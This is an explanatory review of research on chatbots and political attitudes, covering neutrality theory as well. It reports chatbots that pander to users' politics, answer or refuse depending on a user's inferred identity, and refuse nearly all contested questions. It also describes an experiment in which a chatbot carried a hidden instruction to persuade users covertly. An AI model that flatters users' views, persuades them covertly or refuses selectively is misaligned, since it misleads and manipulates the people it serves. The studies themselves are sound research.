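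The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They also measured only the text of the answers, so the audit doesn't show whether the lean affected users' attitudes. In one respect, the audit probably understates how much answers differ in everyday use, because political scientists chose the questions. Democrats and Republicans who ask in their own words may give ChatGPT further clues about what they want to hear. The comparison also misses any adaptation to a user's name or location, which ChatGPT had access to in both settings.

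### Personas who argue back

Answers seem to change much more when the user argues. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI model play five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, trying to persuade them without stating their own ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the character.

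After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied it about 60–70% of the time after talking with the populist right-wing character, and over 85% of the time after talking with the centrist and liberal ones. The softer answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence, so most of them were not false. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whichever character it had talked with.

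Bisbee and colleagues consider their results a likely upper limit, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. The characters also decided when they had won the argument, so one of the measures of agreement depends on an AI model's judgment of its own success. But the two sides were probably not just compromising, because the characters rarely conceded, and the confrontational ones, who conceded the least, got the most agreement.

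To see whether something similar happens with real users, the researchers examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (all conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"), leaving out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective. For each one-unit rise in the user's score, the chatbot's score rose by 0.32. Someone who used only conservative terms would therefore get a reply scoring about 0.64 higher than someone who used only liberal terms. The relationship was slightly stronger, at 0.42, across different conversations by the same user.

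The logs are weaker evidence of pandering than the staged conversations, because a chatbot may repeat the phrase "illegal immigrant" from the question and still give everyone the same facts. They also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. But the logs do show that chatbots pick up political wording from real conversations, often very short ones.

### Who gets an answer at all

A chatbot can also treat readers differently by answering some but not others. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. When the question was whether abortion should be legal, the study scored answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Replies that described both sides without taking a position counted as refusals.

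| System | Refusals | How answers varied with the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Took a position in 35% of answers to strong conservatives and 3% of answers to everyone else |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | When it answered, averaged about 4 for strong liberals and 0 for strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | Refused everyone |

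All six systems in the study readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could adapt, but they mostly held back on abortion. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave everyone the same firm answer. Adaptation therefore seems greatest on questions without a settled answer, where it is also hardest to notice. A user who gets a refusal can't tell that someone else got an answer.

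Hiding the user's identity from a chatbot wouldn't necessarily make its answers neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat. Asked to describe an unidentified user, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, and they usually inferred that this person wanted the Democratic answer.

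Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models' usual leaning is partly an adaptation to the person they infer is asking. That may be right, although they acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. The large shift for Republicans could instead have occurred because the models treated "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one.

### Equal text or equal effect

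A developer that wants to treat both sides of an issue fairly has to choose between giving everyone the same text and shifting both sides' attitudes by the same amount. The same text may move supporters of a wage rise by 6 points and opponents by 2. To move both groups by 4 points, the chatbot would have to work out which group each reader belongs to and fit the text to that group.

Changing every reader's confidence by the same amount can also conflict with describing the evidence honestly. The three readers in the earlier example started out 10%, 50% and 90% confident in the wage claim, and their confidence rose by 15, 25 and 6 points after a study with a likelihood ratio of 3. For each reader's confidence to rise by 6 points, the likelihood ratios would have to be about 1.7, 1.3 and 2.7. The chatbot would have to make the same study sound much weaker to the undecided reader than to the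 one who already agreed.

Models can also misjudge a reader's politics. In Timoneda's experiment, the systems ranked users' ideology correctly after several messages of political conversation, but they do worse with less information. When Bisbee and colleagues showed GPT-4o only a character's opening statement, it sometimes mistook the populist right-wing character for an extreme liberal. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that if a user mentions only a party, the model has to rely on a stereotype of what people in that party think. A Republican who favours a higher minimum wage could then get an answer meant for someone who opposes it.

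The best case for adapting an answer to the reader is when readers trust different sources. Suppose two readers would respond equally to a study if they heard about it from a source they trusted, but the chatbot cites a newspaper that only one of them trusts. Citing one the other reader trusts could make their responses more equal without changing what the chatbot claims about the study.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested a chatbot that always gave the correct answer and fitted its argument to the news sources and style of reasoning it predicted each person would prefer. The 1,265 participants used a five-point scale to rate how far they believed true and false statements about immigration, inflation, fuel and overpopulation, then rated each statement again after seeing three other responses.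 In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one came from the chatbot.

In an experiment by Proma and colleagues, beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth among people who used a chatbot that adapted its arguments to them, and 0.10 points in the control group. They report that the result held across demographic groups, so such a chatbot can make many kinds of people's beliefs more accurate. But no group saw the same correct answer without the tailoring, so an accurate chatbot that didn't adapt its arguments might have done just as well.

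The experiment also couldn't have detected modest differences between groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that, if a trait split the participants into two equal groups, the chatbot's effect would have to differ between them by about 0.11 points to be distinguishable from chance. That is nearly half the overall effect of 0.25.

Every statement in this experiment was either true or false, so the chatbot could vary its argument and still give everyone the same conclusion. The question of whether to raise the minimum wage has no correct answer that a chatbot could give everyone. A developer could require every version of an answer to contain the same facts, but the Princeton audit suggests that this wouldn't be enough to prevent partisan slant, because ChatGPT's answers leaned towards the user's party mainly through emphasis.

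Another option is to start with a fairly generic answer and let the user's follow-up questions shape the rest. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election, suggests this approach, according to Fortune (2025). Readers would all start from much the same text, and the chatbot would have less need to guess their politics. The answers could still diverge during the follow-up conversation, since the characters in the pandering audit also got the answers they wanted by arguing.

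## From individual shifts to a change in the population

In most chatbot experiments, everyone in the treated group reads the text or has the conversation. Outside an experiment, many people never ask the question, so a population's average attitude moves less than the attitudes of the people who see the answer.

### Adding up the groups

The change in a population's average attitude depends on each group's share of the population, its members' chance of seeing the answer, and the answer's average effect on those who see it.

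change in the average = sum over all groups of (share × chance of seeing the answer × effect when seen)

Suppose supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage are equally numerous, and a chatbot's answer raises support by 2 points among readers in both groups. If 60% of supporters and 30% of opponents read it, average support rises by 1.2 points among all supporters and 0.6 points among all opponents. The population's average rises by 0.9 points. The gap between the two groups grows by 0.6 points because more supporters read the answer, even though readers in both groups shifted equally. A researcher who didn't know who had read it could easily conclude that supporters are easier to persuade.

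In the United States, exposure probably differs more by age than by party. If every chatbot user saw an answer that moved them 2 points, adults under 30 would shift by about 1.3 points on average and those aged 65 and over by about 0.5, based on Pew's figures on use.

The last two terms in the sum correspond to an old distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) applies this distinction to election campaigns. It estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning. It still concludes that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democracy at the time, because it is hard to get many people to talk with them.

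The sum should use the answer's effect on the people who see it, who may differ from the participants in an experiment. Suppose half the population follows politics closely. Half of these people see the answer, and it moves them 1 point. Only a tenth of everyone else sees it, but it moves them 3 points. An experiment on the whole population would show an average effect of 2 points, and a survey would show that 30% of people see the answer. Multiplying those two figures gives a shift of 0.6 points, but the true shift is 0.4 because the people the answer moves more are less likely to see it.

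### Repetition and fading

People may see the same slant week after week, while the effect of each earlier answer fades. Suppose a chatbot's answers shift a group's average attitude by 0.1 points a week, and 90% of the accumulated shift remains from one week to the next. The total is 0.1 points after one week, 0.19 after two and about 0.27 after three. It levels off at 1 point, where the 10% that fades each week equals the 0.1 points the answers add.

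| Share of the shift that survives each week | After 8 weeks | After a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.57 points | 1.0 points | 1 point |
| 95% | 0.67 points | 1.9 points | 2 points |
| 99% | 0.77 points | 4.1 points | 10 points |

The totals after eight weeks are so similar that an eight-week experiment could hardly detect the difference, yet the ceilings differ tenfold. A short experiment therefore poorly predicts the effect of years of use unless it also measures fading.

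The available measurements suggest that the effect fades fairly fast. In the presidential experiment, a third of it remained after a month, so if it faded steadily, a little under 80% survived each week. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for longer in a pilot. They paid people to discuss social media for about a week with a chatbot that either argued it was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved people's views by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. These figures imply that roughly 80% to 85% of the effect survived each week.

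However, the effect may not fade so regularly. Between those two measurements, it stayed at about 0.06 to 0.08 SD for several weeks. One belief, that scientists agree social media is harmful, remained about 0.1 SD weaker for eight weeks. If part of each shift lasts indefinitely, the total keeps growing slowly without limit.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues measured both exposure and effect in conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with a choice of DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week on subjects of their choice.

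One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). The chatbot was supposed to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction, but at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

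| Effect in the direction the chatbot argued | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, everyone | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Prior supporters, who heard arguments against | 0.022 SD | 0.42 SD |
| Prior opponents, who heard arguments in favour | 0.057 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

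The hidden effect was only just distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale, and the change of one percentage point was not.

The effect was so small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested questions about money and the economy, which raised the hidden-persuasion group's figure to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

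Exposure accounts for only part of the tenfold difference. The chatbot hedged in some of the mentions, so Velez and colleagues also counted the people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of 0.068 SD on the people the instruction reached. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, but only to a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

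The hidden arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect also had time to fade, whereas people who had the open conversation reported their attitudes immediately afterwards. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was twice as large, at 0.14 SD. But the researchers did not choose these people at random, so this group may have differed from the others in other ways.

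It isn't clear whether repetition increased the effect. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict which people would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but there was no sign of a larger effect in the top third. If each conversation had added the same amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

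The open conversation moved supporters of basic income almost twice as far as opponents, and a rough calculation from the published errors suggests that this difference is unlikely to be chance. Hidden persuasion moved opponents further than supporters, though that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, exposure may explain it. Arguments for basic income were easier to work into the conversation than arguments against, so 65% of those assigned to hear the case in favour saw the subject mentioned, compared with 56% of those assigned to hear the case against. The arguments against also tended to begin by acknowledging the policy's benefits. As in the presidential experiment, the two sides heard opposite arguments, so neither result shows which side is easier to persuade.

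The chatbot pushed the two sides towards each other, so the figure of 0.034 SD is not the change in the population's average attitude either. About 60% of participants supported basic income and 33% opposed it. Ignoring the neutral remainder, the average attitude changed by 0.33 × 0.057 − 0.60 × 0.022, or less than 0.01 SD, while the gap narrowed by about 0.08 SD. For the open conversation, the same calculation gives a fall in average support of about 0.18 SD, because there were more supporters than opponents and they moved further.

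### From one policy to many topics

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. Basic income also fits naturally into more conversations. On their platform, economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A company that hid arguments about abortion in unrelated conversations would probably shift attitudes even less than one that did the same with basic income.

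The experiment measured only the effect of a hidden instruction, because it compared a chatbot that had the instruction with the same chatbot without it. If the unmodified models already leaned one way when people asked about taxes or wages, people in every group received that lean, and the comparison removed its effect. A chatbot's ordinary answers could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the one measured.

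People also see more of an answer they asked for than of an aside. Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite suggest how often people ask about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The larger share exceeds the 3.4% of conversations in which the experimental chatbot raised basic income, but it covers many subjects, so any one attitude may receive very little attention.

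Small shifts on many subjects can add up if they all point the same way. Suppose a slant moved each of twenty policy attitudes 0.034 SD in the liberal direction, and the attitudes had a correlation of 0.25. People differ less in their average over twenty questions than in their answer to any one of them, so the average would move by about 0.06 SD. Hidden asides could hardly achieve this, because a chatbot that gave each of twenty policies as much attention as basic income received would have to raise politics in up to two thirds of its conversations. Even with the restrained version, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the experiment. The experiment didn't test a consistent slant in answers that people had asked for, which would need no such interruptions.

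### Seven weeks on X

A social media feed can show people political content they didn't ask for. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed that an algorithm selected and ordered. The researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other for about seven weeks.

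Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm made their attitudes on policies and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. It made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

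Part of the explanation may be that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds later contained more conservative posts too. A person who turns the algorithm off still sees posts from the accounts it led her to follow. In the fading example, this would mean that the weekly push continues after its original cause is gone. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because the user stops seeing its answers when the conversation ends, unless she returns to the subject or the chatbot's memory brings it up again.

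The amount of political content also differs. About half the posts in the algorithmic feed were political, and they covered many subjects. The 0.12 SD effect is on an index of many attitudes, while the chatbot experiment measured attitudes to one policy, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Many of the posts also came from recognizable activists, so they carried group cues that a chatbot's answer usually lacks.

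The asymmetry may instead be due to differences between the two groups of users. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose deliberately, and they may have been more responsive to new content than the other participants. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other measured traits didn't explain the result, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured ones. If their own explanation is right, finding no change in users' attitudes after removing a slant wouldn't show that the slant had never affected them.

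The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Greater exposure to conservative posts doesn't easily explain the difference, because the algorithm raised their share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). Democrats may have been less receptive, or the extra posts from liberal activists that the algorithm also showed them may have offset the conservative ones.

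### How a shift spreads between people

The population sum leaves out people who never see an answer but talk with someone who has. Conversation can be added to the earlier example, where supporters shift by 1.2 points and opponents by 0.6, by assuming that each person also moves by a fifth of the average shift among the people they talk to. If everyone talks only with their own side, supporters end up moving 1.5 points and opponents 0.75, so the gap grows by 0.75 points. If the two sides mix evenly, supporters move about 1.43 points and opponents 0.83, and the gap grows by only the original 0.6. Mixing changes how the shift is divided between the two sides but not the population's average, which rises by about 1.13 points either way.

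*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated a more complicated version in 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Language models played the participants, who rated each statement on a five-point scale, exchanged ratings and brief reasons over seven rounds, and remembered their last four exchanges. In most discussions, each participant also consulted a chatbot.

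A chatbot instructed to be neutral changed the final average rating by 0.123 points in like-minded groups and 0.069 in mixed ones, compared with discussions without a chatbot. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push each other towards extremes, so a neutral chatbot has more to counteract. A chatbot instructed to disagree with people changed the rating by similar amounts in like-minded and mixed groups (0.128 and 0.123 points). In like-minded groups, the neutral chatbot therefore had almost as much influence as the disagreeing one. If real groups behave this way, a chatbot could give everyone the same neutral answer and still affect some communities more than others.

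The simulation is weak evidence that they do. Grisold and Schneider caution that models simulating people understate the differences between them, and they offer their results as hypotheses to test. Their measure also records the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't confirm that the neutral chatbot made groups more moderate. Even if the chatbot had no influence, two sets of discussions would rarely end with identical averages. The like-minded groups had four members and the mixed ones seven, and averages from smaller groups tend to vary more by chance, which could explain some of the difference.

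### Political comments after ChatGPT's launch

AI text can also reach people who never use a chatbot, because others post it online. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each one from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress. They then compared the change after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date a year earlier.

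The paper concludes that the launch polarized the forum, with liberal-leaning users posting more liberal comments and conservative-leaning users more conservative ones. But its figures show almost no change after the launch.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

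The difference comes almost entirely from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from that year's pattern, not an absolute divergence. They attribute the departure to ChatGPT, but regression to the mean could also produce it. They classified commenters by what they wrote from June to November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use many liberal phrases that autumn would be classified as liberal-leaning and then drift back towards their usual wording in December. By autumn 2022, most of that drift would already have happened.

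Two other results fit this explanation. First, the apparent polarization was about four times as large among people who commented less often, whose classification was noisier because it used fewer comments. Wang and colleagues instead attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, since these people's comments also became longer and more like AI text relative to the earlier year. Second, when the researchers moved the supposed launch date back a year as a check, both groups appeared to move towards the centre.

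The study also found that comments which looked AI-written tended to echo the politics of whatever they were replying to. That would fit experimental findings on sycophancy, but the researchers couldn't observe who had used ChatGPT. They labelled the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human as AI-assisted, a method that would flag some comments even if nobody had used AI. Someone who pastes in a reply from ChatGPT may not have changed her mind, and Wang and colleagues describe their results only as changes in what people posted.

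Comments also became slightly less hostile, by about 0.03 SD. This decline did occur after the launch, so regression to the mean in commenters' political slant doesn't explain it. But the launch came three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, and a political forum may have calmed down once the campaign was over.

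## Whether an AI can be value-neutral towards a whole population

A company that doesn't want to shift its users' attitudes might try to make its chatbot value-neutral. "Neutral" can describe what the company intends, how the chatbot handles competing views, or what happens to readers' attitudes, and a chatbot can be neutral in one sense but not another. Political philosophers distinguished these senses while debating whether governments should stay neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life, and many of their arguments also apply to AI answers.

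### Aim, treatment and effect

*Neutrality of aim* means that a speaker or state does not intend to favour any view. The philosopher John Rawls wanted governments to meet this standard. In *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, Rudisill quotes him as hoping that public policy would not be "designed to favor any comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole outlook on right, wrong and how to live.

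*Neutrality of effect* means that no view gains or loses followers because of what was said or done. Rawls gave up on this kind of neutrality because, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he thought that institutions such as schools inevitably influence which outlooks people adopt, and that trying to counteract this is futile. For example, if a school teaches children about their legal rights, some strict religious communities will probably lose members, even if nobody intends it.

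Rawls's reason applies only partly to a chatbot. A company can randomly assign answers to users, measure the effects and revise the wording, which nobody can do with the constitutions of countries. Such experiments can show how one answer affects users over days or weeks, but they are much less likely to show how years of answers affect the popularity of an outlook.

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten argues that neutrality of aim is too lenient a test and neutrality of effect is too strict. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion the official one because they think citizens will then respect the state more. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true, so their aim is neutral, but most people would call the policy biased. Similarly, a company that only wants to keep its customers could train its chatbot to give the answers that users rate most highly, and end up with a chatbot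 that favours whatever most of the raters believe.

Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing meets that standard. For example, when people are free to leave a community, dull or unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive. Liberals don't usually think the state owes those ways of life any compensation.

Patten's alternative is *neutrality of treatment*, which for a speaker means handling all views by the same rules. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball but only a handful want to play cricket, so only the softball players can raise enough people for a game. The effects are very unequal, but the town has given both groups the same right to use the field.

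He describes three ways for a state to treat views equally, and each has a rough equivalent for a chatbot. A state can stay out of a subject, as a chatbot does when it won't say which party is better. A state can also provide something almost everyone needs, such as a fire service, and a chatbot can explain to anyone how to register to vote. Or a state can help each side in its own way. A town might build both a skating rink and a swimming pool, and a chatbot might write equally careful speeches for a supporter and an opponent of a higher minimum wage.

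Patten defends equal treatment as a matter of fairness. If a town uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else, residents who dislike lacrosse pay for other people's hobby and have less money for their own. Equal treatment gives everyone a fair chance to live by the values they hold. If a view then attracts few followers, its supporters can't fairly blame the state.

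Someone who thinks fairness requires equal success will reject this defence, because on that view equal treatment can amount to standing by while a bully beats up a weaker child. Patten replies that the town would then have to promote cricket until it did as well as softball, which few people would think fair. But he concedes that his argument depends on a broader theory in which justice requires fair shares of resources, not equal outcomes. He also thinks other considerations can outweigh the duty to be neutral.

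The fairness defence applies less strongly to companies than to governments. A company doesn't tax people to pay for its answers, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor. Switching won't help much, though, if all the popular chatbots lean the same way.

Equal treatment is also harder to define for a text than for a playing field. An answer about the minimum wage that gives each side 100 words treats them equally by length, but if one side has twenty good studies and the other has two, it makes the weaker case look as well supported as the stronger one.

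### Three targets for an answer's effects

A company that still wanted neutrality of effect would have to decide what to aim for. An answer's effects can be written as one number for each group. Suppose an answer moves supporters of a higher minimum wage 4 points towards the policy and opponents 2 points away from it, or +4 and −2. The company could set any of these targets:

- **Zero for every group:** each group's effect = 0
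- **Zero on average:** sum over all groups of (share of the audience × effect) = 0
- **No change in the gap:** effect on supporters = effect on opponents

Whether the average effect is zero depends on who is reading. If supporters make up a third of the audience, the average effect is ⅓ × 4 − ⅔ × 2 = 0. If they make up half, it is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = +1.

| Effect on supporters / opponents | Average if supporters are a third | Average if supporters are half | Change in the gap |
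|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +4 / −2 | 0 | +1 | +6 |
| +2 / −2 | −0.7 | 0 | +4 |
| +4 / +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |

The same text can therefore be neutral on average in one country and not in another, and it can stop being neutral when the company gains new users. The company also has to decide which readers to average over. If supporters are a third of all readers but half of the readers who vote, the +4/−2 answer has no average effect on all readers but moves voters by an average of 1 point.

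The change in the gap doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so a company could keep the gap constant without knowing exactly who its readers are. But the +4/+4 answer keeps the gap constant and still wins support for one side. If both groups move by the same amount, the average moves by that amount too, so the only way to keep both the gap and the average constant is to have no effect on either group.

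Even a standard of zero average effect on every group depends on how the company divides its audience. Suppose half of the supporters and half of the opponents are young, and an answer moves young readers up 3 points and older readers down 3. The average effect is zero among both supporters and opponents, but the gap between young and old changes by 6 points. A critic can always divide the audience another way, so only an answer that moves no reader is certain to pass.

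### Why an informative answer moves someone

By Bayes' rule, a chatbot's answer leaves an uncertain reader's belief in a claim unchanged only if the chatbot would be equally likely to give that answer whether the claim were true or false. A chatbot that reports research accurately doesn't meet this condition, because its answer depends on what the research found.

Attitudes can stay the same even when beliefs change, because facts in favour of a policy can offset facts against it. Suppose an answer reports that a higher minimum wage would cost few jobs but raise prices. Someone who cares only about jobs moves 6 points towards the policy, and someone who cares only about prices moves 6 points away. A reader who cares equally about both doesn't move. The company could adjust the answer's emphasis until the average effect on a group was zero, but it couldn't make the effect zero for every reader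 unless they all weighed jobs and prices the same way.

An AI can't be neutral towards a whole population just by taking the middle position, because that favours the people who already hold it. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) gives an example in which one person wants the state to provide a good at level −4 and another wants it at level 6. The state can be equally distant from both by choosing 1. If a third person wants 1, that choice favours him, and no level is equally far from all three. In the same way, a chatbot that always recommends a modest rise in the minimum wage favours people who want a modest rise.

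Iwasa adds that the state could get closer to neutrality by choosing an absurd level such as 1,000, which would leave all three people almost equally far from what they want. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an answer equally useless to everyone.

### Refusals and the choice of baseline

Refusing to answer is the most obvious way to avoid influencing anyone, but whether it succeeds depends on the baseline against which influence is measured. The philosopher Joseph Raz raised this problem with an example that Iwasa describes. In it, Uruguay has no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but could supply something useful to both countries that only one of them is short of. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to be neutral. But most people would say that starting to supply it after the war had begun would break Uruguay's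 neutrality.

Raz concluded that whether an action is neutral depends on the baseline, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline over another. He also distinguished neutrality from fairness. A father who stays out of his children's quarrel may be neutral, but if he knows that the older, stronger child will win, the younger one can reasonably feel let down.

Chatbot answers raise the same problem. Suppose a group's support for a higher minimum wage would average 54 after its members read a chatbot's answer. The table compares that average with what it might have been otherwise.

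| What the group does instead | Average support | Effect of the chatbot's answer, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 50 | +4 |
| Gets a refusal, then searches the web | 52 | +2 |
| Reads an encyclopedia entry | 53 | +1 |
| Watches a campaign video for the policy | 58 | −4 |

The answer can appear to promote or undermine the policy. The refusal isn't neutral either, since its effect is +2 compared with reading nothing and −2 compared with the answer.

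Experiments show that a chatbot's measured effect on beliefs depends on what it is compared with. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes two in which people explored US crime rates or vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who looked nothing up, but the researchers found no detectable difference in accuracy between ChatGPT users and people who searched the internet.

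Tappin thinks the correct baseline for measuring how chatbots affect society is whatever people would have done without the chatbot. That is a good answer to Raz if the aim is to measure a chatbot's effect, though researchers often don't know what people would have done. But it doesn't make the baseline neutral. If the group in the table would otherwise have watched the campaign video, a chatbot would have to be as persuasive in favour of the policy as the video to have no effect by that comparison.

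Existing policy can also easily be mistaken for a neutral baseline. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports on an experiment at the University of Waterloo in which six chatbots gave advice on policy dilemmas. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

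The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and described each plan as either new or existing. Across 28,800 responses, the six chatbots favoured the plan about 34% of the time when it was new and about 70% when it already existed. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

A chatbot that tends to support existing policy treats political parties alike in one sense, because each party benefits when its own policies are in force. But it favours people who are content with current policy over those who want to change it. If one state has raised its minimum wage and another hasn't, the chatbot may advise both to keep their current policy. It would then side with supporters of the rise in the first state and with opponents in the second.

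Some caution about change is sensible, since a new policy can bring problems and risks that an existing one has already been through. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which language models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same advice required a "yes". A chatbot with that tendency would reject both a new policy and the repeal of an old one. The Waterloo experiment measured only the chatbots' advice, so it doesn't show whether the advice changes anyone's attitudes.

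### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept that complete neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the AI systems people can choose from.

| Approximation | What it constrains | How attitudes could still shift |
|---|---|---|
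| Refusal | Text: no answer | Readers look elsewhere, or keep views they might have revised |
| Avoidance | Text: a related fact in place of an answer | Readers may take the fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Text: all reasonable views | Each side may come away surer of its own view |
| Output transparency | Text: a label on a slanted answer | A labelled answer can still persuade |
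| Uniform neutrality | Text: the same answer whoever asks | The same answer can move groups by different amounts |
| Reflective neutrality | Text: an answer that shares the user's leaning | Groups may move further apart |
| System transparency | Published information about the system's leanings | Users who know about a slant can still be influenced |
| Neutrality through diversity | The range of systems available | People may choose systems they already agree with |

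None of the eight definitions from Fisher and colleagues constrains how an answer affects what the user thinks. Each definition is a formula, and the formulas describe only the answers, the systems and what the developer knows about the user. Uniform neutrality, for example, is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that a system M should answer question x in roughly the same way whether it has information K or L about the person asking.

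Some of the approximations probably limit effects in practice. Warnings of bias weakened ChatGPT's influence in the experiment on economic beliefs but didn't remove it, and a label on a slanted answer might do the same. The effect of avoiding a question is less predictable. A chatbot asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that the current share is 30%. Fisher and colleagues point out that readers may take this fact as approval of the current share, which would again favour existing policy.

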